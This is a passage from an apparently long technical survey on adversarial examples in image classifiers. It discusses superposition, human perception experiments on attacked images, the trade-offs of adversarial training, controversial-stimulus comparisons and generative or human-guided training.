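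The dimension of these regions is also limited as evidence about output alignment. Most of the sampled images look like static, so, as with the fooling images described earlier, the classifier's labels disagree with people's answers only if people are allowed to answer "none of these". The labels disagree even without that option when images in the "cat" region still look clearly like something else.

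### Features that share directions

Researchers who study the inside of networks have proposed superposition as another cause. A layer with 500 units can represent more than 500 features if it stores each as a direction in its activity and lets the directions overlap slightly. This works well when only a few features are active at a time, which is usual in ordinary images.

Suppose that feature i has strength a_i and direction v_i, where each direction has length 1. Reading feature j from the layer's activity h then gives

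v_j · h = a_j + Σ_{i≠j} a_i (v_j · v_i).

The sum is the interference from other features. If three other features are active at a strength of 0.05 and each overlaps feature j by 0.1, the interference is 0.015. An attacker who activates 100 such features at the same strength can raise it to 0.5. Many small effects add up, much as they do across pixels in the linear argument described earlier, but here the overlaps between features determine which changes work.

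Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 units. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature was active. Networks that stored more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable to attack, except where features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, so in these networks superposition and robustness affected each other.

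Real networks are harder to test, because nobody knows their true features or can directly set their amount of superposition. Gorton and Lewis therefore used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features. The autoencoders were more accurate on more robust versions of ResNet-18, which suggests that those versions have less superposition. In the last stage of the network, attacked images activated about 351 features on average, compared with about 126 for unaltered images. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that reducing superposition would make a real network robust.

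Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) come closer to a direct test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They trained small networks to find the class with the most evidence, while forcing the information through a narrow layer. The overlaps between the directions that represent classes in this layer predicted the attacks with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When the layer had one dimension per class, the overlaps disappeared and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example, because any change that altered the network's answer also altered the right answer.

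The theory also explains why some attacks transfer from one network to another. When the training data allowed many arrangements of directions, different networks arranged them differently and only 5 per cent of attacks transferred. That rose to 98 per cent when correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every network.

For real images, Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer. On CIFAR-10, the overlaps between class directions correlated with the effects of attacks at 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions. With ten dimensions, one per class, the correlation fell to 0.16, but some attacks still succeeded, so overlap in the final layer can't be the only cause. The two-dimensional network also classified only 58.7 per cent of images correctly, compared with 89.3 per cent for the ten-dimensional one.

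Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but they don't claim that it is necessary. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the evidence from deep networks as more indirect than that from small ones, because it comes from comparing attacks with the output layer's weights, without identifying features in earlier layers. Overlaps between features in those earlier layers might explain some of the attacks that the output layer's weights don't.

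### Which explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible because they account for different things. Ford and colleagues' geometry shows how close errors must be to an image if a network misclassifies noisy copies of it, and non-robust features are one explanation for why such errors exist. The invented classifier with the hidden pattern of signs illustrates both. Its typical image is 0.55 from the boundary, so by Ford and colleagues' formula the classifier would misclassify about 1 per cent of noisy copies at σ = 0.24.

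The explanations based on non-robust features and on superposition conflict more directly. Gorton and Lewis interpret the experiment with mislabelled images differently from Ilyas and colleagues. In their view, the alterations contain mixtures of useful features that interfered with each other inside the attacked network, and a new network can learn from those mixtures. The fragility would then come from how the network stores its features rather than from the features themselves. Stevinson and colleagues similarly argue that the same feature could be robust if a network stored it separately and fragile if it overlapped with others. The data would still matter, because correlations in the data influence how features overlap.

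A single network can easily be both oversensitive and excessively invariant. It may respond to faint patterns in one direction of image space and fail to respond to a change of object in another. Very large class regions are also a form of invariance, since enormously different images within them get the same label.

The explanations cover different kinds of images. Reliance on texture and background accounts for mistakes on unaltered photographs. Excessive invariance can also account for them, when a network responds to the surroundings and ignores the object. Errors in noise connect attacks with some kinds of distortion, but they don't explain why a network misclassifies a stingray on a beach. The evidence for non-robust features, large class regions and superposition comes mainly from attacks and synthetic images. A network without these three faults might still associate stingrays with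 water and misclassify one on a beach.

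## Are people misled by the same images?

Researchers who measure robust accuracy assume that people would still give an altered picture its original label, but they seldom test this. If the alteration changes people's answer too, a network that gives the new answer agrees with people but still counts as wrong. Some of the disagreement described so far could therefore be an artefact of how researchers score attacks.

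What counts as misleading a person is not obvious. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, point out that an adversarial example is meant to cause a mistake, not to make a model differ from people. If differing from people were the definition, nobody could make an adversarial example for people, because their answers would always be right. Elsayed and colleagues therefore counted an answer as a mistake if it differed from the label people had given the unaltered photograph.

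### Photographs shown for a fraction of a second

Elsayed and colleagues designed their attacks to fool ten networks at once, since a change that fools many networks is more likely to fool another. They also gave each network a first layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does away from the centre of gaze, which kept the attacks from relying on detail that people cannot see.

The 38 participants saw each picture for about 60 to 70 milliseconds, followed by a series of high-contrast random patterns, and then pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". Some pictures had the attack's pattern of changes added to them, while others had that pattern turned upside down, so that the changes were just as large but no longer matched the picture. If attacks only made pictures harder to see, the two versions should have caused about the same number of errors.

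People made more errors on the attacked pictures. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which appears to report the same data, puts the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 32 brightness steps, four times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. The effect on networks was far larger. A ResNet not used to build the attacks got about 9 to 13 per cent of the attacked pictures right, compared with 85 to 93 per cent of those with the flipped pattern.

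In another condition, neither answer was correct. For example, a participant choosing between "cat" and "dog" might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog". People chose the targeted animal more often than chance, so the changes must have suggested a particular class as well as obscuring the original one.

Elsayed and colleagues say that people generally still see the original object when they have no time limit. Veerabadran and colleagues later tested 50 people on pictures of cats and dogs without a limit. They were wrong 13.5 per cent of the time with the attack and 8.9 per cent with the flipped pattern, perhaps because the attack covered parts of the picture that help to tell the two animals apart. Because people mostly answer correctly when they have time, their mistakes after a 70-millisecond glimpse don't justify a network's mistakes on unambiguous pictures.

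### Guessing a network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2018) tested whether people could guess the labels that networks give to adversarial images. They used images that other researchers had made only to fool networks, including 48 of the patterned fooling images from Nguyen and colleagues. In most of the eight experiments, participants were told that a machine had labelled each picture, and they tried to guess the label.

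When participants chose between the network's label and one other label from the set, they picked the network's 74 per cent of the time. When they chose from all 48 labels, 88 per cent of participants matched the network more often than chance. In another version, participants simply answered "What is this?", again choosing from 48 labels, and 90 per cent of them matched the network more often than chance.

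The 88 per cent figure is the share of participants counted as agreeing with the network more often than chance, not the average rate of agreement. Someone who guesses at random among 48 labels for 48 pictures will match the network once on average, so a participant with only two matches counts as above chance. The method also counts half of those with exactly one match. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated that about 45 per cent of participants would pass by this method if they guessed at random. They reanalysed the data to find the average share of pictures on which a participant chose the network's label.

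| Pictures | Task | Agreement (%) | Chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterned fooling images | Network's label or a random one | 74.2 | 50 |
| Patterned fooling images | Network's first or second choice | 61.6 | 50 |
| Patterned fooling images | Guess the network's label from 48 | 10.1 | 2.1 |
| Patterned fooling images | "What is this?", 48 labels | 10.0 | 2.1 |
| Images like television static | Match one of eight images to a label | 29.0 | 12.5 |
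| Altered handwritten digits | Network's digit, with the original excluded | 16.0 | 11.1 |
| Photographs with a small altered patch | Network's label or a random one | 73.5 | 50 |
| Objects with an altered surface | Network's label or a random one | 59.6 | 50 |

None of the 335 participants who chose from 48 labels agreed with the network on as many as half the pictures. Certain pictures, such as one that simply looks like a chain-link fence, accounted for a disproportionate share of the agreement. People's most common answer differed from the network's label for about three-quarters of the pictures.

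Dujmović and colleagues then tested how much people's agreement with a network depends on the choices offered. One picture contains a glowing orange curve, and a network labelled it "volcano". They asked people to choose between "volcano" and three alternatives that fit an orange curve about as well: "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten such pictures, people chose the network's label 28.5 per cent of the time, barely above the 25 per cent expected by chance. When the alternatives were random, people chose it 49.8 per cent of the time.

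People's agreement with the network also depended on which images they saw. For each of ten classes, a separate group picked the most and least typical of five fooling images. Agreement was above chance for the most typical images and below chance for the least typical, although the network was equally confident about both. Dujmović and colleagues also generated new static-like images, and agreement on these was at chance.

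Firestone reviewed the first draft of the paper by Dujmović and colleagues, and the journal published his comments. He replied that he and Zhou had only set out to refute the description of the fooling images as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", and that 10 per cent agreement does so when chance is 2 per cent. He also objected that researchers who pick rival labels by eye are bound to find some that other people also like.

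Both sides are right, but about different questions. The pictures share visible features with the things the networks name, yet people don't single out the network's label. Choosing rival labels by eye is a fair way to test whether people share the network's answer, because one label that fits better is enough to show that they don't. It would be a poor way to estimate typical agreement. The network had all those rival labels among its thousand classes and still gave "volcano" more than 99 per cent confidence.

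### Choosing between pictures and naming them

Zhou and Firestone themselves distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. A forced-choice test cannot show which of the two a person's answer reflects.

Veerabadran and colleagues found that the same alterations can sway a network far more than they sway people. They made two versions of one photograph, each altered towards a different class, and showed them side by side for as long as the participant wanted. For example, one version of a photograph of an omelette might be altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks participants chose the more cat-like picture, and in others the more truck-like one. With a budget of only 2 brightness steps, about 390 participants chose the version altered towards the class they were asked about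 52 per cent of the time. A network not used to build the attack did so 85.3 per cent of the time.

The effect on people was small but reliable, and it grew with the budget. Its direction also changed with the question they were asked, so they were not just choosing the sharper or less damaged picture. This fits the suggestion that some of the faint patterns networks use are weak versions of things people recognise.

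People can have such a preference without changing what they call the picture. Suppose a person weighs evidence as a classifier does, with a logit of 10 for "omelette" and 0 for "cat", and one version of the picture raises the logit for "cat" to 0.08. If the choice between the versions follows the logistic function, the person will pick that one as more cat-like 52 per cent of the time. But if asked to name it, the person would say "cat" about 49 times in a million instead of 45. Even the network's 85.3 per cent would require raising the logit by only about 1.8, which would leave "omelette" far ahead.

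Participants also made few errors when they classified single pictures directly, even at 16 brightness steps. The forced-choice results are therefore good evidence that people and networks share some sensitivities, but they barely reduce the disagreement about what the pictures show.

### Changes that do alter people's answers

Attacks built on adversarially trained networks have a much stronger effect on people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered photographs using several versions of ResNet-50, one trained normally and the others on attacked images. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and classified it as one of nine kinds of animal.

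Image changes designed using the ordinary network had almost no effect on people's answers. With the most effective robust network and the largest permitted changes, people chose something other than the original animal about 90 per cent of the time. When the changes were designed to make people choose a particular animal, they did so about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent by chance. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

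Gaziv and colleagues limited the total length of the change, ‖δ‖₂, to 30. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values in each picture, that would be about 20/255 per value, or about two and a half times a change of 8/255 at every value. They call this a low budget because random changes of the same length hardly affect people. The comparison is a little generous, since coordinated changes can form a visible animal, which random changes cannot do.

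Whether these pictures fool people depends on the standard. Elsayed and colleagues judged answers against the original photograph, so calling an altered photograph of a dog a "bird" was a mistake. Output alignment instead compares a network's answers with what people say about the altered picture, so if both call it a bird, they agree. Gaziv and colleagues found that people's answers changed in much the same way as those of a second robust network, though the pictures had to be altered about twice as much to have the same effect on people.

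### Test images whose labels no longer fit

In the standard benchmark, too, people can notice a change without being misled by it. They easily notice changes of 8/255, according to *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), but someone can see that a picture of a horse has been tampered with and still call it a horse.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues examined the failures of a very robust CIFAR-10 network to find out how often the original label still fits an attacked image. The network's robust accuracy, estimated with AutoAttack at 8/255, was 73.71 per cent, leaving 2,629 failures among the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 attacked images and rated their confidence as low or high, then did the same for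 the originals. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images.

The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39 per cent of these, the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer, so the attack seems to have produced a picture of something else. The rest showed no clear object.

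People's average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46 per cent if they labelled all 7,371 unseen images correctly. This implies that they misread about 36 per cent of the 2,629 images they saw. The attack did not cause all of those errors, because the same people got more than a tenth of the originals wrong. Many of these 32-pixel pictures were already hard, and the network would have misclassified about 630 of them without any attack.

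The count of 727 is rough, since three colleagues who know the data set and expect altered pictures are not typical observers, and a different rule for validity would give a different number. It is also unclear how far the result applies to larger photographs, where a change of 8/255 leaves much more of the object's detail visible. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes similar cases within the same budget on the hundred-class data set CIFAR-100. In one, both the model and human observers took an altered house for a road. That observation is informal, but it supports the main point that keeping changes within 8/255 does not guarantee that the original label still fits.

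Even when an altered image is invalid, the network may still be wrong about other versions of the same photograph. The attack produced only one altered version of each photograph, often using much of the budget. A smaller change might have fooled the network while people still saw the original object.

### What remains of the gap

People have never faced the kind of attack that researchers use to measure a network's robust accuracy, because that attack follows the network's own gradients and nobody can calculate gradients for a person's visual system. Gaziv and colleagues acknowledge this, and Bartoldson and colleagues say that their figure of 90.46 per cent does not estimate how people would do under direct attack. All these experiments used attacks built on networks, so the attacks could affect people only by transferring to them.

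A fairer comparison is with a network that also faces an attack designed for other networks. In the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, such a network, a ResNet, failed on most pictures, while people made only a few more errors. But the ResNet was much more like the attacked networks than people are. Elsayed and colleagues leave open the possibility that, even with unlimited time, people are highly vulnerable to changes that attacks on such networks do not find.

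Nobody therefore knows people's robust accuracy, and the evidence doesn't show that people are robust where networks are fragile. We can still say that a network and people disagree on a particular picture, such as when the network calls an altered picture of a horse a ship and people with time to look call it a horse. This holds whether or not some other change would have misled the people.

For ordinary networks, these corrections make very little difference. Attacks built on them can reduce their accuracy to zero at 8/255 but hardly affect what people call the pictures. Invalid labels matter mainly for the most robust networks, because attacks on those networks do change what people see.

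Removing the 727 invalid images raises the robust accuracy of the network that Bartoldson and colleagues tested from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent. It also raises average human accuracy, estimated in the same way, from 90.46 to 96.46 per cent, so people stay about 17 percentage points ahead.

Some of the 1,902 remaining failures may be ambiguous, since the three people got only about 83 per cent of them right on average. They made about 985 errors in total, so even if each error fell on a different image, all three gave the original label on at least 900 images that the network got wrong, or about 9 per cent of the test set. Three people are too few to establish that nearly everyone would agree on each of these images, but it is very unlikely that all 900 are ambiguous.

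People also classify images more accurately than models do when both see pictures overlaid with the same visible pattern. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared them on photographs covered by a geometric mask at several opacities. As the mask became more opaque, people's accuracy fell gradually, while the models' fell steeply. At the highest opacity, even the best models misclassified about 13 per cent of the images that people identified correctly.

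## Can training bring a classifier's answers closer to people's?

Adversarial training, the most widely studied defence against attacks, trains a network on attacked versions of its images, each with its original label. It aims to keep the network's answers stable, but a stable answer isn't necessarily the one people would give. Researchers have therefore directly compared people with adversarially trained networks and with networks trained in several other ways.

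### Training on the worst change

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss J as low as possible on the training images as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the worst loss within the perturbation budget as low as possible on average:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of J(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δ_i| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The inner maximisation is the attack problem described earlier, and the outer minimisation is the usual adjustment of weights. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the program approximates it. For each batch of images, it holds the weights fixed and runs a few steps of projected gradient descent to alter the pixels. It then holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on them. Because the weights have changed, the program has to attack each image again the next time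 it comes up. With three attack steps, each batch takes about four rounds of backpropagation instead of one.

A linear model with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, shows how this changes what a network learns. The model is right when y·s is positive, where s = Σ_i w_i x_i is its score. The worst change within the budget lowers y·s by ε Σ_i |w_i|, so adversarial training in effect tries to keep

y·s − ε Σ_i |w_i|

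positive. A weight helps only if the two classes differ at that pixel value by enough to outweigh the second term.

The invented pattern of plus and minus signs described earlier fails this test. It adds 30.7 to y·s on average, but an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can take away 96.4. Suppose a visible marking also makes 300 pixel values brighter by 0.2 in one class and darker by 0.2 in the other. With weights of the same size, the marking adds 60 and the attacker can take away only 9.4. Adversarial training therefore favours the marking and discards the pattern, even though the pattern predicts the class of unaltered images very well. This is one reason to expect adversarially trained networks to be less accurate on ordinary photographs.

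### Gains under attack and losses without one

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for all 186 adversarially trained networks on four RobustBench leaderboards. The table covers two of these leaderboards and gives accuracies in per cent.

| | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | ImageNet, ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of robust networks | 98 | 30 |
| Most robust network, clean accuracy | 93.6 | 78.8 |
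| Most robust network, robust accuracy | 75.3 | 62.1 |
| Average robust network, clean accuracy | 87.5 | 73.1 |
| Average robust network, robust accuracy | 53.4 | 46.7 |
| Best ordinary network, clean accuracy | 99.5 | 91.0 |

Both leading networks use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies an adversarially trained network after training. Bunzel found no RobustBench entries newer than 2024, so later networks may do better.

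Training greatly improves accuracy under attack, since an ordinary CIFAR-10 network has a robust accuracy of about zero. But the most robust network still fails on about a quarter of the test images. It gets 6.4 per cent wrong without any attack, and known attacks can change its answer on another 18.3 per cent. Some of these altered images no longer fit their labels, as the human check by Bartoldson and colleagues showed for a similar network, but they are only a minority of the failures.

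The measured loss in clean accuracy depends on which ordinary network a robust one is compared with. On ImageNet, the average robust network is 17.9 points below the best ordinary one, CoCa, but CoCa was trained on images and text together, so the gap also reflects differences in design and data. When Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same design, the average loss on ImageNet was 8.5 points. On CIFAR-10 it was 7.9 points for the 41 networks with an exact match. The true loss on ImageNet may be larger, because some of Bunzel's scores for ordinary networks come from older training recipes, although better ones exist.

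Newer robust networks lose less clean accuracy. Their average on ImageNet rose from 62.6 per cent for those published in 2019 to 77.4 per cent for those from 2024. But if recorded labels are a fair guide to people's answers, a network that loses eight points of clean accuracy through adversarial training agrees with people less often on the pictures it is most likely to be given.

### Signs that robust networks are more like people

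Adversarially trained networks seem to rely more on features people can see. In 2019, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues looked at how strongly each pixel affects a network's loss. Displayed as a picture, these values look like static for an ordinary network, but for an adversarially trained one they tend to follow the edges and other visible parts of the object. If an attacker keeps changing an image's pixels in the direction that raises the adversarially trained network's loss, the image starts to look like something else to people.

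This fits the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, in which image changes designed with a robust network altered people's answers, while changes designed with an ordinary one hardly did. Other researchers have used robust networks to design images that alter activity in monkeys' visual cortex. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) cites recent work in which robust networks gave stronger control over this activity than ordinary ones.

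They point out, however, that images can transfer in this way even if a network and people only partly correspond. Suppose adding a mane makes both a network and a person more likely to call a picture a lion. They may still differ on how much mane turns a dog into a lion, or on whether the body matters more. Both will call an image with a very large mane a lion, so researchers can't use it to find where they differ. For that, researchers need images on which the network and the person give different answers.

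### Images that make two models disagree

*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) proposed a way to make such images without assuming a correct label. The researchers search for an image that two models confidently classify differently, then ask people what it shows. People can't give the same answer as both models, so their answers count against at least one of them. An ordinary attack doesn't guarantee this, because a large enough change to the image may also alter what people see, and they may then give the same answer as the model.

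Suppose model A should answer a and model B should answer b. The controversiality of an image is

min{ p_A(a), 1 − p_A(b), p_B(b), 1 − p_B(a) },

where p_A(a) is the probability that model A gives to class a. The score is high only if all four numbers are high, which means that each model accepts its own label and rejects the other's. The search starts from random static and changes the pixels to raise a smoothed version of this score. Golan and colleagues replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each class, so a model could also report that an image contains no digit, or more than one.

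The researchers first compared nine models for recognizing handwritten digits. Thirty people saw 720 controversial images and 100 ordinary test images and rated how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. The researchers then correlated each model's probabilities with these ratings. Images designed to make two standard networks disagree were usually meaningless to people, although each network confidently detected a different digit. Even a network trained on many images without digits found digits in such pictures.

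The result was quite different when one of the two models was generative. A standard, or discriminative, classifier learns only which label goes with an image, while a generative classifier learns what images of each class look like. The generative model that predicted people's ratings best has a separate network for each digit, trained to reproduce images of that digit. It classifies an image by checking how well each of the ten networks can account for it. When the search set this model against a standard network, people almost always recognised the resulting image as a digit, and it was the same digit that the generative model detected.

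#### Why the generative models did best

Suppose, for example, that an image has a single measurement x, which averages 0 for 3s and 10 for 7s, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A discriminative classifier learns that values above 5 mean "7", and its confidence grows with distance from that boundary. At x = 30, which is unlike either digit, it gives odds of e²⁵⁰ to 1 for "7" over "3". A generative classifier also calculates how likely each measurement is for each digit. For a 7, a value of 30 is only e⁻²⁰⁰ times as likely as the average value of 10, and it is even less likely for a 3, so the classifier can reject both labels.

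The generative classifier's advantage depends on being allowed to reject both digits. If it had to divide all its confidence between "3" and "7", it would give exactly the same odds as the discriminative one. So part of its success with the digits comes from images that people would call "none of these". But on many of the others, people recognised one digit while a standard network confidently detected another.

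Golan and colleagues tested two other explanations. Ten standard networks trained separately, one per digit, didn't match people better, so having a network for each class was not enough. Features from a network trained on ImageNet didn't outperform the generative model either.

#### Small photographs

The digit model reportedly doesn't scale up to photographs, so for CIFAR-10 the researchers used a hybrid called a joint energy model, trained both to classify images and to model how they are distributed. They compared it with six other models, using 420 controversial images and 60 ordinary ones for each of two groups of 30 people. The hybrid predicted people's ratings best overall, followed by two adversarially trained networks. A network with the hybrid's design but trained only to classify did clearly worse than all three.

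On the controversial images alone, however, the hybrid was not significantly better than the adversarially trained networks. On ordinary photographs, a standard network first trained on ImageNet predicted people's ratings best. The generative digit model was worse than the standard networks on ordinary digits. No model in either experiment predicted people's ratings as well as other people's ratings did.

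### Four robust networks and sixty people

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, adversarially trained networks answered more like people than most ordinary networks did. Reznik and colleagues looked for images that robust ImageNet networks disagreed about, to find out where these networks still differ from people. Such images often show nothing that people recognise when they are made from static, so the researchers searched among pictures from BigGAN, a network that generates images resembling ImageNet photographs.

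BigGAN takes 128 random numbers and a list of class weights. The search adjusted the 128 numbers and the balance between two classes, such as "lion" and "race car", to minimise

−log f₁(A | x) − log f₂(B | x),

where f₁ and f₂ are the two networks' probabilities for their assigned classes. At each round, the program tried 22 settings, scored the resulting pictures and moved towards the better ones, for up to 500 rounds. It didn't need gradients from the networks, so a defence that only hides the gradient could not have stopped it.

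The researchers used four kinds of animal (lion, golden retriever, tailed frog and indigo bird) and four kinds of vehicle (race car, garbage truck, military plane and container ship). These eight classes give 56 ordered pairs, and the four networks give six pairs. For each combination of class pair and network pair, the researchers ran at least eight searches and kept the three most controversial pictures, 1,008 in all. Each of the 60 participants judged 168 pictures without a time limit, so every picture received ten answers. Participants chose between the two classes used in the search and marked each choice as "certain", "hesitating" or "guessing".

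The table gives each network's results on the 504 pictures that the search made to have that network disagree with another. Accuracies are in per cent, and robust accuracies are for a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0 | 42.2 | 51.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8 | 60.1 | 50.8 |
| Swin-L | 79.7 | 62.3 | 49.3 |
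| ViT-B | 74.7 | 49.7 | 48.6 |

None of the networks' rates of agreement with participants differs significantly from the 50 per cent expected by chance. On the same pictures, the majority answer of the other nine participants matched a given participant's answer 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time, so the pictures were not simply ambiguous. Even when all ten participants agreed, the networks matched them only 45.3 to 54.5 per cent of the time. When participants marked an answer "certain", the networks matched it 48.0 to 52.6 per cent of the time, while the majority of the other participants matched it at least 92.6 per cent of the time.

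A measure that also takes confidence into account gave slightly more favourable results. It compares how strongly a network and a person prefer one class over the other across many pictures, and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. ConvNeXt-L scored 0.15 and ResNet-101 scored 0.10, both significantly above zero, while the two transformers' scores were not clearly different from zero.

### How much of this the design forces

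The four agreement figures average exactly 50 per cent because of the test's design. On every picture, one network prefers A and the other prefers B, and the participant has to choose A or B, so each answer agrees with exactly one network. Whatever people answer, the average over the two networks must be 50 per cent, apart from small effects of how the researchers averaged over participants. This is also true for unanimous pictures alone and for "certain" answers alone, so the fact that agreement didn't rise with consensus or confidence is much less informative than it first appears.

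Reznik and colleagues reply that the design did not force any particular network to score 50 per cent. They simulated participants whose answers followed one network's preferences, with enough random variation to match the disagreement among real people. That network agreed with the simulated participants 85.5 to 87.9 per cent of the time on its own pictures.

The simulation shows that one network could have scored well, but not all four. If one had scored 87 per cent, the other three would have averaged about 38. The experiment with these targeted pictures compares the networks with one another, and it found that none was clearly closer to people than the others. It doesn't measure how close any of them is. Suppose two networks each agreed with people on 99.99 per cent of all recognisable pictures and made different mistakes on the rest. A search for pictures on which the networks disagree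 would find only those mistakes, and their average agreement with people on those pictures would still be 50 per cent.

The targeted pictures do show that robust networks make such mistakes and that a search can find many of them. Two people picked at random gave the same answer to a picture 81.3 per cent of the time, and on average 88.1 per cent of the answers to a picture matched the majority. With ten answers per picture, these figures imply that all ten people agreed on at least 260 of the 1,008 pictures. On each of those, one of two leading robust networks preferred the other class.

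The universal claim is that a model gives people's answer on every unambiguous input. Whether these pictures refute it depends on what people would have said without the two labels. Someone who sees an odd shape with four legs may confidently prefer "lion" to "container ship" but never call it a lion unprompted. Reznik and colleagues say that some of the shapes are easy to recognise and others are ambiguous or hard to describe. The selection rule likewise required only that each network prefer its assigned class to the other one, so its first choice among all thousand classes could have been something else. An experiment in which people name the pictures freely, or can answer "neither", would show how many of the 260 or more are unambiguous.

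### Networks that the search did not target

The average is no longer forced when a network judges pictures made so that two other networks would disagree, because every network judging them this way could in principle match people. On these pictures, the original four networks agreed with people 64.6 to 72.0 per cent of the time. Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks from RobustBench, which had played no part in making or choosing the pictures. Their agreement with people ranged from 60.7 to 73.2 per cent and averaged 67.3 per cent, 14 points below the 81.3 per cent agreement between two people.

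The two-option format makes this gap look smaller than it is, because guessing already gives 50 per cent. If we count chance as 0 and perfect agreement as 1, the networks score about 0.35 and people 0.63.

However, the choice of pictures put the networks at a disadvantage. The researchers chose pictures that robust networks, rather than people, disagreed about. The 17 other networks had similar training to the ones used to choose the pictures, and in some cases a similar design. The 14-point gap was therefore measured on pictures for which robust networks are unusually unreliable, and it would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs. Reznik and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have hidden weaknesses, which are hard to find because nobody can easily run such a search against an individual person.

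Among the 17 networks, more robust ones did not agree with people more. The correlations of agreement with size, clean accuracy and robust accuracy ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, and none was significant. But with only 17 networks, a correlation would need to reach about 0.48 to be significant even if it were the only one tested, so these tests could have missed a moderate relationship.

These results are consistent with the networks' robust accuracy, because adversarial training controls a network's answers only within 4/255 of its training photographs, and the generated pictures lie far outside that range. Stability can even be harmful when a small change alters what people see but the network keeps its answer, a failure called excessive invariance. Adversarial training makes networks ignore many faint patterns that people ignore, but it doesn't directly teach them where people draw the line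 between a lion and a dog.

### Learning the images as well as the labels

Generative training could supply some of this guidance, because a network that models whole images has to learn how the parts of an object fit together. Priyank Jaini and colleagues tested the idea on a large scale in 2024 by using text-to-image generators as classifiers. Roughly, such a classifier adds noise to a picture and checks which class description best helps the generator remove it. The generators relied more on shape than on texture, much as people do. Reznik and colleagues also describe the generators' accuracy on unusual images as near-human and their errors as closely matching people's.

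It is hard to tell whether generative training was responsible, since those generators also differed from ordinary classifiers in size, design and training data. Max Wolff and colleagues reported in 2026 that removing fine detail from the images given to a discriminative model reproduces part of the generators' advantage.

Chang Ortega and colleagues removed most of these differences by training a series of joint energy models with the same design and data. A joint energy model uses the ordinary logits for two purposes. If f_c(x) is the logit for class c, then softmax gives the class probabilities as usual, while the model's estimate of how likely the image itself is follows

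p(x) ∝ Σ_c exp(f_c(x)).

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same number to all of an ordinary classifier's logits doesn't change its answer. Logits of 5, 3 and 0 give the same class probabilities as logits of 2, 0 and −3. In a joint energy model, however, an image with the second set of logits is about 20 times less likely than one with the first. Generative training raises this likelihood for real images and lowers it for images the model produces.

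The researchers combined the two goals with a weight α, from 0 for purely discriminative training to 1 for purely generative training, and compared 11 values on six kinds of human data. The best value was always between these extremes. It was about 0.3 for relying on the same parts of an object as people do, 0.8 for matching the spread of answers in *CIFAR-10H*, and mostly 0.5 or 0.6 for the other kinds of data. On pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, the best models trained on both goals chose the shape about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 96 per cent for people.

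A network trained at α = 1 never learns from labels, so its poor result on the classification tasks is expected. Adding some generative training to a discriminative network, without changing its design, did make it more like people, but the improvement was limited. The hybrids' errors on distorted images were still less like people's than those of the large text-to-image generators, and no single value of α was best for everything. Chang Ortega and colleagues also didn't report how the networks respond to attacks, so it remains unknown from their results whether the hybrids would avoid the failures that remain after adversarial training.

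### Training on people's judgements and on more images

A more direct approach is to include human responses in the training. Peterson and colleagues trained a network on the spread of people's labels for each image, which brought its probabilities much closer to people's on CIFAR-10. But people have to label every training image many times, and the labels don't record why an image looks like a cat.

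Other human data carry more information per image. In one kind of experiment, people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. In 2025, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues described training a model to imitate these choices, using it to produce similarity judgements for a much larger collection of images, and training other networks on those judgements. These networks matched people's similarity judgements better and performed better on some unusual images.

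People can also mark the parts of a picture that help them to recognise it. The training program then adds a penalty to the usual loss when the network relies on other parts:

J(θ, x, y) + λ · (difference between the network's map and the human map),

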